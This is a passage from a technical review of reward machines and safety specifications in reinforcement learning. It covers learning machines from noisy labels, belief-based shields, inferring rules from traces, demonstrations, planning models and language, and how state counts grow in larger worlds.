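A general-purpose model could reduce the need for labelled data. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o images of the traffic environment and asked it for the colour of the agent's cell. With the naive method and independent updating, its answers predicted the automaton state nearly as well as those of a custom-trained network. They tested this only on recorded episodes and did not train an agent with it.

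### Learning the machine from noisy sensors

So far the designer has supplied the machine. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, learns it from noisy traces while the agent trains. (Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, tested an earlier version only in grid worlds.) It works as follows:

1. Each proposition has its own sensor with known error rates. Bayes' rule turns each reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
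2. After an episode, the program draws ten possible versions of the trace. In each version, a random draw with the sensor's probability decides whether a proposition was true at a given step.
3. The environment reports whether the episode ended in success, in failure or in neither, and every version receives that outcome. Versions that come up often get more weight.
4. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
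5. The agent trains with PPO, which receives the environment state and the belief over machine states. If that belief predicts the outcomes of episodes too poorly, ILASP searches again, and the new machine replaces the old one only if its score is better.

Methods that assume perfect labels have to fit every trace. The weights allow ILASP to treat an odd trace as a sensor error, but a rare real event can look the same. Parac and colleagues counter this by adding example traces generated from the previous machine, and by giving successes, failures and unfinished traces the same total weight as groups.

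The agent's reward also comes from the belief:

$$r_t = \big(b_{t+1}(q_{\text{acc}}) - b_t(q_{\text{acc}})\big) - \big(b_{t+1}(q_{\text{rej}}) - b_t(q_{\text{rej}})\big),$$

where $q_{\text{acc}}$ is the state for a finished task. If the belief in a violation rises from 0 to 0.28, the agent loses 0.28. Reward shaping works in the same way as with a known machine state, except that the potential is now an average, $\sum_q b(q)\,\Phi(q)$. Parac and colleagues set $\Phi(q)$ to the number of machine states minus the shortest distance from $q$ to $q_{\text{acc}}$. In their example, the robot moves from a state with a potential of 3 to an even split between potentials of 3 and 4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus is $0.9 \times 3.5 - 3 = 0.15$.

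The experiments compared Prob-IRM with an agent given a correct handcrafted reward machine, with recurrent PPO, and with ISA, an earlier method that learns a reward machine but assumes the labels are correct. The first three tasks take place in the office grid. In the others, the agent steers a ball into moving coloured balls.

| Task | Prob-IRM against the handcrafted machine | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
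| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver coffee | Equal in the end, but slower | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Comparable | Good only without noise | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Comparable, but worse with the noisiest sensor | Good only without noise | Fails |
| Touch red, green, blue in order | Close | Good only without noise | Much slower |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Equal | Good only without noise | Slower, but succeeds |
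| Touch red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | No progress |

The comparison with ISA is good evidence that a learner should account for noise, except in the last row, where ISA ran out of time because of how Parac and colleagues batched its examples. The comparison with recurrent PPO is harder to interpret because the methods with a reward machine also received shaping rewards, which recurrent PPO did not.

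The noise was also milder than it sounds. Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the share of alarms that are correct. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its alarms to be correct. Only 28% of the lava detector's alarms in the earlier example are correct. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy (or two sensors, when the robot had to fetch coffee and mail). The sensor for decorations, which the robot must not break, was perfect.

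Two further tests made that sensor unreliable as well. In one, the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, and Prob-IRM did better than the correct machine. False readings gradually pushed the correct machine's belief towards "delivered", which could end the episode too early. The learned machine's belief rose more slowly. This compensated for a fault in the belief update, but a designer who reads such a machine to understand the task could be misled.

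In the other test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the sensors. Their average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee but 0.59 for decorations. This score combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Neither the learned nor the handcrafted machine led to an optimal policy. Parac and colleagues report returns but not how often the robot broke something.

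Longer tasks are harder to learn. With sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, slightly worse on four and far worse on five. If each detection has an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time, so ILASP gets few clean examples of success. ILASP's search also took up to 75% of the running time for the four-location task with the noisiest sensor, compared with under 0.01% for coffee delivery.

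One of three limitations that Parac and colleagues discuss is that Prob-IRM treats each time step as independent when it updates beliefs. A robot that stays by the coffee machine for three steps therefore raises its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new information. This had little effect in their experiments, but because the reward depends on the belief, an agent could in principle learn to loiter wherever a sensor is unreliable.

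The learned machine can also omit a necessary step. If the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, "go to the office" fits every trace, so the shortest machine has no coffee step. The lava rule could lose its wood step in the same way if every path to the workbench in training went past a tree. The machine would then permit a crossing without wood on a map where a path to the workbench avoids the trees.

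The learner can also cycle between two wrong machines. If reaching either A or B counts as success, leaving one out may carry a smaller penalty than adding a transition for it, so ILASP alternates between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely because each switch takes more evidence than the last. In their example, the hundredth machine requires about 500 million new traces.

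Prob-IRM assumes that the environment always reports success and failure correctly, which is a more serious limitation for safety. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide these reports. But if nobody notices a violation, Prob-IRM has no failed trace from which to learn the rule that was broken.

### A reward machine as memory

A reward machine can also help with hazards and goals that are out of view, by recording what the agent saw earlier. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of a 2019 paper, illustrates this with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or blue room. The agent sees only the room it is in and earns a reward of 1 for each cookie it eats.

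In the hallway, the agent's observation is the same whether the cookie is in the green room, in the blue room or nowhere. A machine with four states keeps these cases apart:

| Machine state | What it records | What leads to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $u_0$ | No cookie | The start, or eating a cookie |
| $u_1$ | A cookie in the green or blue room | Pressing the button |
| $u_2$ | A cookie in the green room | Seeing it there, or finding the blue room empty |
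| $u_3$ | A cookie in the blue room | Seeing it there, or finding the green room empty |

A single-state machine would give the same rewards, so the extra states serve only as memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine "perfect" if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. They prove that the best policy based on the current observation and a perfect machine's state is optimal for the whole problem, and that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. With noisy movement or sensors, each step may produce a belief the agent has never had before, and a finite machine may then only approximate a perfect one.

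"Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning" describes a method that searches for a reward machine that predicts which labels can follow which, instead of relying on one designed by hand. In three partially observable environments, the method significantly outperformed several learners that used recurrent networks as memory.

The same device could record that a creeper was last seen in the left tunnel. But it needs detectors that correctly label everything in view, so it helps with hidden hazards but not with wrong labels. Counterfactual experience is also misleading here, as it was with the bridge, because the learner would reuse the step of finding a cookie in the green room as if it had happened in $u_3$, where it never could.

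### Budgets when the state is hidden

A constrained POMDP has the same objective and budgets as a CMDP, but the policy can depend only on the agent's history or belief. The cost of action $a$ under belief $b$ is the average

$$c(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, c(s,a).$$

In a single crossing with the lava detector from before, the agent earns a fixed reward for crossing, and its budget allows a 1% chance of touching lava. Without the detector, crossing carries a 2% risk, so the agent can cross half the time. With the detector, it can cross whenever there is no alarm, which uses only 0.1 percentage points of the budget. It can use the rest to cross after 47% of alarms, so it crosses 96% of the time overall. This is the best policy within the budget, even though each crossing after an alarm carries a 28% risk.

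It also relies on the detector's error rates being correct. If the detector misses 30% of the lava instead of the assumed 5%, the same policy has a 1.26% chance of touching lava, which exceeds the budget.

Real problems involve many such decisions in a row, which makes the calculation much harder. Linear programming solves a CMDP over a finite list of states, but a POMDP generally has infinitely many beliefs. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, note that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, even with a complete model, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Adding a budget can't make the general problem easier, because a budget too large to matter leaves the original problem unchanged.

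A learner can avoid this calculation by using a recurrent network and adjusting a multiplier as usual. But it then needs the true costs during training, and Carr and colleagues point out that recurrent learners don't guarantee safety during or after learning.

### Shields that track every possible state

Carr and colleagues make the problem more manageable by ignoring probabilities. Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action and observation, it works out which states could follow and removes those that don't fit what the agent observed. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy could still keep it safe with certainty. Probabilities don't matter for this test because it allows no risk at all, whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 99%.

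Different versions of the problem require different knowledge:

| Problem | Which transitions are possible | Probabilities | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in a constrained POMDP | Exact list | All of them | Average cost stays within budget |
| Shield that avoids bad states | A list that omits none, though it may contain extra ones | Not needed | The agent never enters a bad state |
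| Shield that also keeps the goal reachable | Exact list | Not needed | The agent also reaches the goal eventually, if it keeps trying every permitted action |

A shield that only avoids bad states may leave the agent with no permitted action, so Carr and colleagues use one that also keeps the goal reachable. Computing it can take exponential time in the worst case, though they say practical methods exist. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible sets of cells the agent might be in, which exceeds a million if 20 cells look identical. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth by dividing the shield into smaller ones.

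Like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, this one is very cautious because it ignores probabilities. In the four-cell corridor from the beginning of this report, the agent still has a 10% chance of being in the first cell after moving east twice. If a step west from that cell led into lava, the shield would forbid going west, even if the chance of being there were one in a million. The lava detector is even more of a problem. Because it sometimes misses lava, its silence never rules out lava ahead, so the shield blocks the step whether the risk is 0.28 or 0.0011. To let the agent move, the designer has to accept some risk or find a detector that never misses.

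In their experiments, Carr and colleagues report that agents explored safely only with the shield. Giving an agent the list of possible states without blocking any actions helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices. Agents that trained with a shield and then lost it gradually learned to imitate it and kept their better performance, although this is not guaranteed outside the experiments.

In Minecraft, the list of possible transitions would have to include a creeper appearing in any dark cell out of view. The shield would then have to treat most unlit tunnels as dangerous and permit very little. If the designer leaves creepers off the list, the agent can move freely, but the guarantee no longer covers them.

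## Where the rules come from

Someone has to write that list of transitions, as well as the lava rule and its automaton. This is slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers have tried to get rules from four other sources.

| Source | Input | Method | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traces | Labels and rewards from the agent's own episodes | A solver finds the smallest machine that fits | A reward machine | It permits a harm that no trace contains |
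| Demonstrations | Expert behaviour and the task's reward | A search finds a rule that the expert keeps and a reward-seeking learner breaks | A temporal formula | It mistakes a habit for a rule, or misses a rule that nobody had a reason to break |
| Planning models | High-level actions, with what each one needs and changes | A planner finds every way to reach the goal | A reward machine for the task | It leaves out whatever the model leaves out, and contains no prohibitions |
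| Language | A description of a task or rule | A neural network translates it | A map of forbidden cells, or a machine with detector code | The translation looks plausible but is wrong |

Learning rules from experience poses a safety problem because an agent may find out that an act is forbidden only after someone has done it.

### The smallest machine that fits the traces

Suppose an agent receives rewards from a reward machine that it can't see. It can record the labels and rewards of each episode and look for a machine that would have produced them. Many machines fit any finite set of traces, so most methods choose the smallest. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask a constraint solver whether a machine with one state fits, then one with two states, and so on. For each size, the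 solver looks for a transition function $\delta$ and expected rewards $o(q,\sigma)$ such that

$$|o(q_t,\sigma_t) - r_t| \le \epsilon, \qquad q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t,\sigma_t)$$

at every step of every trace in its collection. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest random error in a reward, which the agent has to know in advance. Without it, two deliveries with identical labels that earned 0.95 and 1.05 would rule out every machine.

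The earlier reward machine for the lava rule, which gives 10 for the prize and −100 for illegal lava, shows how much such a method can learn from each trace when the rewards have no noise. Each row of the table adds one trace to those above it. Several machines may tie for smallest, and the table gives one that is wrong.

| New trace | Reward for lava | A smallest machine that fits | What it wrongly permits |
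| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wood, workbench, lava, prize | 0 | One state | Lava at any time |
| lava | −100 | Two states, switching at wood | Lava after wood alone |
| wood, lava | −100 | Two states, switching at the workbench | Lava after the workbench alone |
| workbench, lava | −100 | Three states, counting any two stops | Lava after the workbench and then wood |
| workbench, wood, lava | −100 | Three states, for any stop and then the workbench | Lava after two steps on the workbench |

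The agent has now fallen into lava four times, and the solver can still return a wrong machine. The correct machine also has three states and has fitted the traces since the fourth row, but the traces give the solver no reason to choose it over the wrong one.

Corazza and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds a machine with the correct expected rewards if the agent keeps taking some random actions. In an environment with lava, those random actions include the violations the method needs. The proof also assumes that noise doesn't hide differences between rewards. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a penalty of only 0.1 for illegal lava, a one-state machine with an expected reward of −0.05 for lava fits both legal and illegal crossings.

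Corazza and colleagues tested the method on a mining task with noisy prices, running each method 10 times. When a trace contradicts the current machine, their learner first tries to adjust the expected rewards, and searches for a new machine only if that fails. Their learner found the optimal policy faster than one that replayed each surprising episode 20 times and averaged the rewards. An older method that assumes exact rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, the replaying learner got stuck because it rarely saw the same episode even five times. All three methods did equally well without noise.

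The mining map also contains traps, which end the episode with a reward of 0. An ordinary step earns 0 too, so the solver cannot use the rewards in a trace to distinguish a trap from an ordinary step.

Neural networks can learn the detectors and the automaton together. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a network to predict rewards from camera images or positions. The network contains a soft version of an automaton that maintains a probability distribution over its states, which the agent's policy receives as an extra input. Over five runs per task, agents trained this way generally earned more reward than agents using a recurrent network. The advantage was clearest on tasks where the agent always had to avoid certain objects. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for each violation, which makes it easier to learn which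 event mattered. If they are right, the method's strong results on these tasks depend on the agent violating the prohibitions during training.

### Working backwards from an expert's choices

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a hidden reward machine without using rewards or labels. It assumes a complete model of how the agent moves and access to an expert's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each cell after each history.

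If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, it must be remembering something about them. On the shore, for example, the expert walks forward if it has finished the errand and turns away if it hasn't. The two histories must therefore lead to different machine states. A solver searches for a transition function and a labelling function that together send the two histories in every such pair to different states.

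Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of machine states. For 16 cells and four machine states, that is 256 steps, but 9 were enough in their tests. One test used a 4 × 4 grid where a robot carried goods between two corners and avoided a danger zone of four cells. The solver returned 12 solutions that differed only in the names of states and labels, and all 12 put the danger zone in its own group.

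In a second test, the robot patrolled four rooms. Histories of 9 steps produced 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 GB. An active version of the method started with histories of 6 steps and then queried the expert's behaviour only where the remaining candidate machines disagreed. It needed 290,000 pairs and about one hour instead of two. In its better setting, it narrowed the candidates down to the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials.

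The danger zone result is encouraging, but it still depends on violations. The solver distinguishes cells only by how they change the expert's later behaviour, so it needs data on what the expert does after entering the zone. Here the expert was a mathematical policy defined for histories that include entering it. A human expert would have to walk through the zone or correctly predict what they would do next. The solver also recovers only labels and transitions, so a separate step must identify the zone as bad.

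### Rules that experts follow without stating them

Inverse constraint learning starts from demonstrations and a known reward, and looks for the rule that explains why the expert didn't earn more. In Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, the rule is a temporal formula. The method works like a game between a learner that seeks reward and a search that looks for rules:

1. The learner trains a policy to maximise reward.
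2. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas. A formula's score is the share of the learner's trajectories that break it, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. Longer formulas lose points.
3. The learner trains a new policy that maximises reward under the best formula. It tracks the formula with an automaton, spreads the cost of a violation evenly over the episode, and adjusts a multiplier.
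4. The search resumes with the trajectories of all policies so far.

The search compares the learner's own violations with the expert's behaviour. These violations are harmless in a simulator, where Cho and colleagues learned their rules before moving to a real robot arm.

The score depends on the reward because a behaviour can be missing from demonstrations for several reasons. Suppose no expert in the grid ever touches lava, visits the northern meadow or uses a boat. Lava is forbidden, the meadow contains nothing the experts need, and their map has no boats. Crossing the lava would have saved time, so the experts' detours suggest a rule, but their staying out of the meadow doesn't, since a trip there would only have wasted time. ILCL handles the meadow correctly, because the rule "never enter the meadow" gains no points unless the learner goes there. But it can't learn anything about boats,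 which neither the experts nor the learner had a chance to use.

An expert might also ignore a profitable shortcut out of habit. If experts use a permitted shortcut in 5% of episodes, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 demonstrations contains it, and the search may then forbid it. With 100 demonstrations, the chance falls to 0.6%. (Cho and colleagues used 20 for their navigation tasks and 100 for the others.) More demonstrations don't help with the opposite error, in which the search misses a real rule because breaking it earns nothing in the demonstrated task. A learner that gains nothing from burning houses won't burn any, so a formula forbidding it scores no points. The rule will then be missing if a later task makes fire useful.

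Cho and colleagues tested four rules in simulation and compared ILCL with five other methods. ILCL had the lowest violation rates in the training environments, though its rate reached 32.5% in one navigation task. In new environments, it violated the rule for inserting a peg into a shallow hole in 63.3% of episodes. Cho and colleagues explain that an episode counts as a violation if the agent breaks the rule at even one time step, and that the multiplier allows some violations in exchange for reward.

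To test the formulas separately, Cho and colleagues checked 1,000 trajectories per task that obeyed the learned formula against the true rule. The share that broke the true rule was 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation tasks, 0% for wiping a surface and 11.2% for the peg task. Some formulas are close to the true rule but have gaps. In one navigation task, the agent always had to avoid red, and had to avoid blue until it reached green. The learned formula is roughly "(always avoid red, and avoid blue) until green". An episode that starts in green satisfies this immediately, so the agent may then enter red. Perhaps no demonstration started in green.

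### Machines from a planning model

A planning model lists the high-level actions in an environment, what each one requires and what it changes. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of building a bridge in a Minecraft-like world. An agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed, and it can collect the two materials in either order.

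Earlier methods built a reward machine from one plan, so an agent next to the toolshed might still have to walk to the factory if the plan went there. Varricchione and colleagues search for every plan that reaches the goal. Their machine records progress along all of them and gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes. They prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. If the planning model also covers everything a fastest route needs, the best policy reaches the goal as fast as possible.

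They tested this on three tasks with 10 maps each, training each agent for 10 million steps. The agents with the full machine earned more reward in all three tasks but learned more slowly. On one map, where the task was to get either gold or a gem, the agent with the full machine reached a gem in 60 steps. An agent that had to use a rope bridge to reach gold took 63 steps, and one that had to use an iron bridge never finished. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

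"Permissive" here means the machine accepts every way of completing the task, which isn't always desirable. If the model lists both felling a tree and dismantling a villager's house as ways to get wood, the machine accepts both, and the agent takes whichever is quicker. A machine built from the tree plan alone would avoid this, but only because that plan happened to be harmless.

The machine doesn't encode prohibitions either. A designer could specify that crossing lava requires a bridge, but in a planning model that only means crossing doesn't work without one. An event that fits no plan leaves the machine's state unchanged, so Varricchione and colleagues' agent would receive the usual −1 reward for stepping into lava and continue. The model could still supply the facts for a separate safety automaton, so no agent would have to touch lava to learn them.

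### Prohibitions in plain English

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced an early test of whether agents could follow prohibitions written by ordinary people. Their benchmark, HazardWorld, has a grid version and a robot version, with 984 and 2,381 sentences from paid online workers. It covers three types of constraint:

- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter a kind of cell, such as lava at most five times.
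- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, such as more than two steps from water.
- Sequential constraints depend on the past, such as no water after walking on grass.

A network called the constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's view as input. It marks the cells it classifies as forbidden and predicts how many violations the sentence allows. For sequential constraints, it also has a memory of where the agent has been. A second network chooses actions from the agent's view, the marked cells and the predicted limit.

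In training, the agent received a penalty whenever it broke the rule in its sentence. The final test used new maps, new sentences, a different reward and no penalties. In the grid, for example, a key that had earned the agent 3 points now lost the agent 3. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark was still far from solved.

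The agent could follow a prohibition in a new task without first violating it there. However, the types of constraint were the same as in training, where the agent had learned to follow them from its violations.

### A foundation model as the author

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a modern language model, so it has already read about lava, keys and doors. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use such models to write the whole reward machine:

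1. A generator model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes the states, transitions and rewards.
2. A critic model looks for errors, and the generator revises its work. This can repeat for several rounds, and a person can check the result.
3. The models write and review a short Python function for each event in the same way. Together these form the labelling function.
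4. The generator also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

For DoorKey, a small grid where the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal, the models produced this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $u_0$ | Has the key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | Door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_1$ | No longer has the key | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
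| $u_2$ | At the goal | $u_3$ | 1.0 |

The code for "has the key" checks whether the agent is carrying a key. The code for the door searches the whole grid for an open door. Both read the simulator's internal data, which a physical robot would not have.

An embedding function turns the instruction $l_u$ for machine state $u$ into a vector $z_u$, and the policy chooses actions from $(s_t, z_{u_t})$ instead of receiving the state as a number. Instructions with similar meanings have similar vectors, so practice at picking up a red key also helps with picking up a blue one. The agent's reward is the environment's reward plus the reward machine's.

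Creus Castanyer and colleagues report most results as learning curves, averaged over three runs, and print few exact scores. The main results were:

| Environment | Training steps | With the generated machine | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGrid, DoorKey | 10 million, levelling off after about 300,000 | Highest reward at every grid size, on fixed and random maps | Lower reward |
| MiniGrid, three longer tasks with keys and doors | 10 million | Near-perfect reward on all three | No progress |
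| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | 10 million | Consistently collects wood, stone, iron and a diamond | Minimal progress |

On MiniGrid, the alternatives were a plain deep Q-network, one with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. On Craftium, the alternative was plain PPO, rewarded only for the diamond.

These tests show that intermediate rewards help greatly when the final reward is rare, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had already found with handmade machines. No agent in these tests used a handmade machine, so they don't show how a generated one compares. The stronger evidence for using language instructions comes from XLand-MiniGrid, where one agent learned up to 10 tasks at once. It kept a high success rate only when it had both the machine's rewards and the instruction vectors. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that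 combined familiar steps, without further training.

ARM-FM did not test prohibitions. Its machines contain penalties, but these are for lost progress, such as dropping a key or moving away from an object. The prompt also tells the generator to use as few states as possible and to group irrelevant events under "else", which leaves the state unchanged. A burning village would fall under "else" unless the generator classified it as relevant. It might well do so, since a model trained on text about fire could propose a rule before any agent starts a fire, but this has not been tested.

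### Checking a generated rule

Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open models write reward machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and used a language model to judge whether the results were correct. Larger models were correct much more often, and Qwen3-32B was among the best. Some models were better at writing machines than code. The judge was also a Qwen model, so it may have missed some of Qwen3-32B's mistakes.

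Their published reward machines suggest that review by a critic isn't enough. For robot arm tasks, the machine gives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 when the arm drops it. An arm that keeps approaching, grasping and dropping the object therefore gains 0.2 per cycle. The standard prompt asks the critic to rule out this kind of exploit. The trained arms showed no sign of using it, and they usually succeeded more often than arms without the machine.

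The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. Its transitions run from wood to stone to iron to diamond, but its reward lines all refer to the first transition, so read literally, it rewards only the wood. Since the agent learned the whole sequence, this may be a printing error, or the training code may have interpreted the lines differently.

A simple program could catch both faults by searching for cycles with a positive total reward and for reward lines that match no transition, but checking the machine's structure can't reveal a missing prohibition. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work, but that would need a statement of what the machine is supposed to do.

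Designers can use handwritten traces to test for missing prohibitions. They can give the machine "lava" as the first event and check whether it assigns a penalty, then try "wood, lava" and "workbench, wood, lava". The same traces, labelled with the rewards they should earn, could replace real accidents as input to Corazza and colleagues' solver. Prob-IRM, which learns from episodes marked as successes or failures, could use invented failures in the same way. An agent can learn a prohibition without violating it if somebody can describe a violation using events that the labelling function outputs.

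## Why specification becomes harder as the world grows

A person can describe violations of the lava rule by hand because the rule involves three kinds of event and one errand. In a larger world, the agent has more to keep track of and meets objects that no rule mentions. Some hazards are also too rare to appear in any test.

### Machines that double with every item

Suppose the agent must collect $n$ different materials, in any order, before it may cross the lava. The reward machine needs a separate state for each set of materials the agent might already have. There are $2^n$ such sets, so it needs 1,024 states for 10 materials and about a billion for 30.

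The state counts of separate rules multiply in the same way. Ten rules with four automaton states each have $4^{10}$ joint states, or about a million. Monitoring them is still easy, because a program can run the ten automata side by side and store ten small numbers. Other methods are harder to scale because they have to cover every combination. A table of values needs an entry for each one, counterfactual experience recalculates every step for each one, and the game solved to build a shield has to include them all.

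A short formula can also produce a huge automaton. Suppose signs around the map display door codes of $n$ binary digits, one digit per step, and the agent may enter a code at a keypad only if it has seen that code on a sign. An LTL formula for this rule has a length of order $n^2$, since it only has to require that the code on some sign match the entered code digit by digit. But a deterministic automaton reads the trace once, and the agent could later enter any code, so the automaton's state must record the whole set of codes seen so far. There are $2^n$ codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ possible sets, which is 256 for three digits and about 4.3 billion for five. This doubly exponential growth makes some translations from LTL impractical.

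Most prohibitions need far fewer states than the door codes. "Never touch lava," for example, needs two on any map. The number of states also grows more slowly with the pure-past formulas of Varricchione and colleagues, because the mask stores one bit for each part of the formula, so $m$ parts give at most $2^m$ states. But the door codes are still not easy, because a pure-past formula would need at least $2^n$ parts to distinguish $2^{2^n}$ sets.

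### One policy per item instead of one per set

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of reward machine for tasks whose parts can be done in any order. Its main example is a robot that collects boxes from a grid and takes them to a station one at a time.

The designer writes a numeric reward machine, which has a counter for the boxes still to collect. Its only input at each step is whether the counter fell, reached its goal or stayed the same, so the machine is the same size for two boxes or 200. However, the agent can't learn from it directly, because the machine returns to the same state after each delivery and that state doesn't record which boxes are left. (The environment's state could record this, but then, with $n$ boxes, every position would have $2^n$ versions.) A program has to expand the numeric machine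 into a larger one.

In an agenda reward machine, each state's label gives its distance from the start, the set of subtasks still to do, and the current objective. States with the same label merge. Whether the robot collects box 1 or box 2 first, it ends up in the same state once it has both, with only the trip to the station left. Merging removes the duplicate states for different orders but still leaves a state for each set of remaining boxes.

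A coupled reward machine splits every state where the robot has a choice into one state per remaining subtask, and the robot counts as being in all of them at once. It can then learn a single policy for each subtask, such as "reach box 1", and reuse it whatever else remains. With $n$ boxes and a station, that is $n+1$ policies. To choose between subtasks, the robot keeps an estimate $\eta(u)$ of the number of steps from machine state $u$ to the end of the task. After an episode that took $K$ steps from $u$, the update is

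$$\eta(u) \leftarrow \eta(u) + \alpha\,\big(K - \eta(u)\big).$$

If $\eta$ is 12 for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, the robot goes to box 2.

Policies trained in isolation can be short-sighted, like the cheetah that overshot each point. The learning algorithm, QCoRM, therefore lowers the reward for a subtask if the whole episode took longer than the best so far, or if the agent completed the subtask faster than in the best episodes. Without this adjustment, the cheetah again learned to reach one of its targets without slowing down.

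The experiments used 10 runs of up to a million steps for each method:

| Environment | Largest task | Result on that task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with boxes | 8 boxes | QCoRM finds an optimal policy first, then the counterfactual learner; the hierarchical learner fails |
| Office | Coffee for 6 offices | QCoRM is faster than the counterfactual learner |
| Moving coloured balls | 5 balls | QCoRM is fastest |
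| Simulated cheetah | 4 positions | Only QCoRM succeeds |

QCoRM's running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while that of the counterfactual and hierarchical learners grew exponentially. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory above five boxes. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because six boxes have only 64 subsets, and the failure probably comes from a translation that creates separate states for different orders of the same boxes.

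Eight boxes is still a small task. The table of $\eta$ values has an entry for every machine state, so 30 boxes would need at least a billion entries. Each entry is a single number, which makes the growth much less demanding than before, but it is still exponential in the number of boxes.

Levina and colleagues also claim to prove that QCoRM keeps the optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning. This can't be true for every task, because some tasks need more than one policy per subtask. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with an office six cells to the left and another six cells to the right. It must fetch coffee for the left office and then for the right one, making a separate trip for each. One coffee machine stands in the corridor, three cells to the right of the start. The other is two cells inside a side room that opens off the corridor three cells to the left. The best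 route uses the side room for the first coffee and the corridor machine for the second, and takes 22 steps. On this route, just left of the middle, the robot has to go left for its first coffee and right for its second. A single "get coffee" policy based on position can't do both, and the best deterministic one takes 24 steps.

### Rules about kinds of things

A rule like "never harm a villager" has to cover villagers the agent hasn't met. If each villager has a separate proposition, the designer has to update the rule whenever a new villager appears. A single proposition, "harmed a villager", avoids these updates, but the designer then has to add a similar proposition for every other group a rule might mention.

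Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, replace propositions with first-order logic, which can refer to objects by their properties. FORM stands for first-order reward machine. Its labelling function reports facts about individual objects, such as $\text{yellow}(o_1)$ when the agent is on checkpoint 1, which is yellow. The machine's transitions can then use two quantifiers:

- $\exists X.\,\text{yellow}(X)$ is true when the agent is on any yellow checkpoint now.
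- $\forall X.\,\text{yellow}(X)$ is true once the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state.

For the second kind, the machine keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since the last transition. "Visit all yellow checkpoints" then needs only one state, however many checkpoints there are. The agent's policy still depends on which checkpoints it has visited, so it receives an extra yes-or-no input for each. There are again $2^n$ combinations of these inputs, but a neural network doesn't have to list them. Levina and colleagues object that a single state gives the agent no guidance about what to visit next.

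The machine doesn't have to come from a designer. The agent starts with an empty machine and acts at random until it completes the task once. The logic-programming system ILASP, which Prob-IRM also uses, then looks for the smallest machine that accepts the successful traces and rejects the others. Whenever a new trace contradicts the machine, ILASP searches again. For ordinary propositions, it has to consider

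$$(|U|-2)\,(|U|-1)\cdot k \cdot 2|P|$$

possible conditions on transitions, where $|U|$ is the number of machine states, $k$ the number of alternative transitions allowed between two states, and $|P|$ the number of propositions. With 6 states, 2 alternatives and 13 propositions there are 1,040. With 8 states and 4 alternatives there are 4,368, and ILASP has to find the right combination of them. Quantifiers add some conditions of their own, but they reduce $|U|$ and $k$. The table gives the time for the search that found the correct machine.

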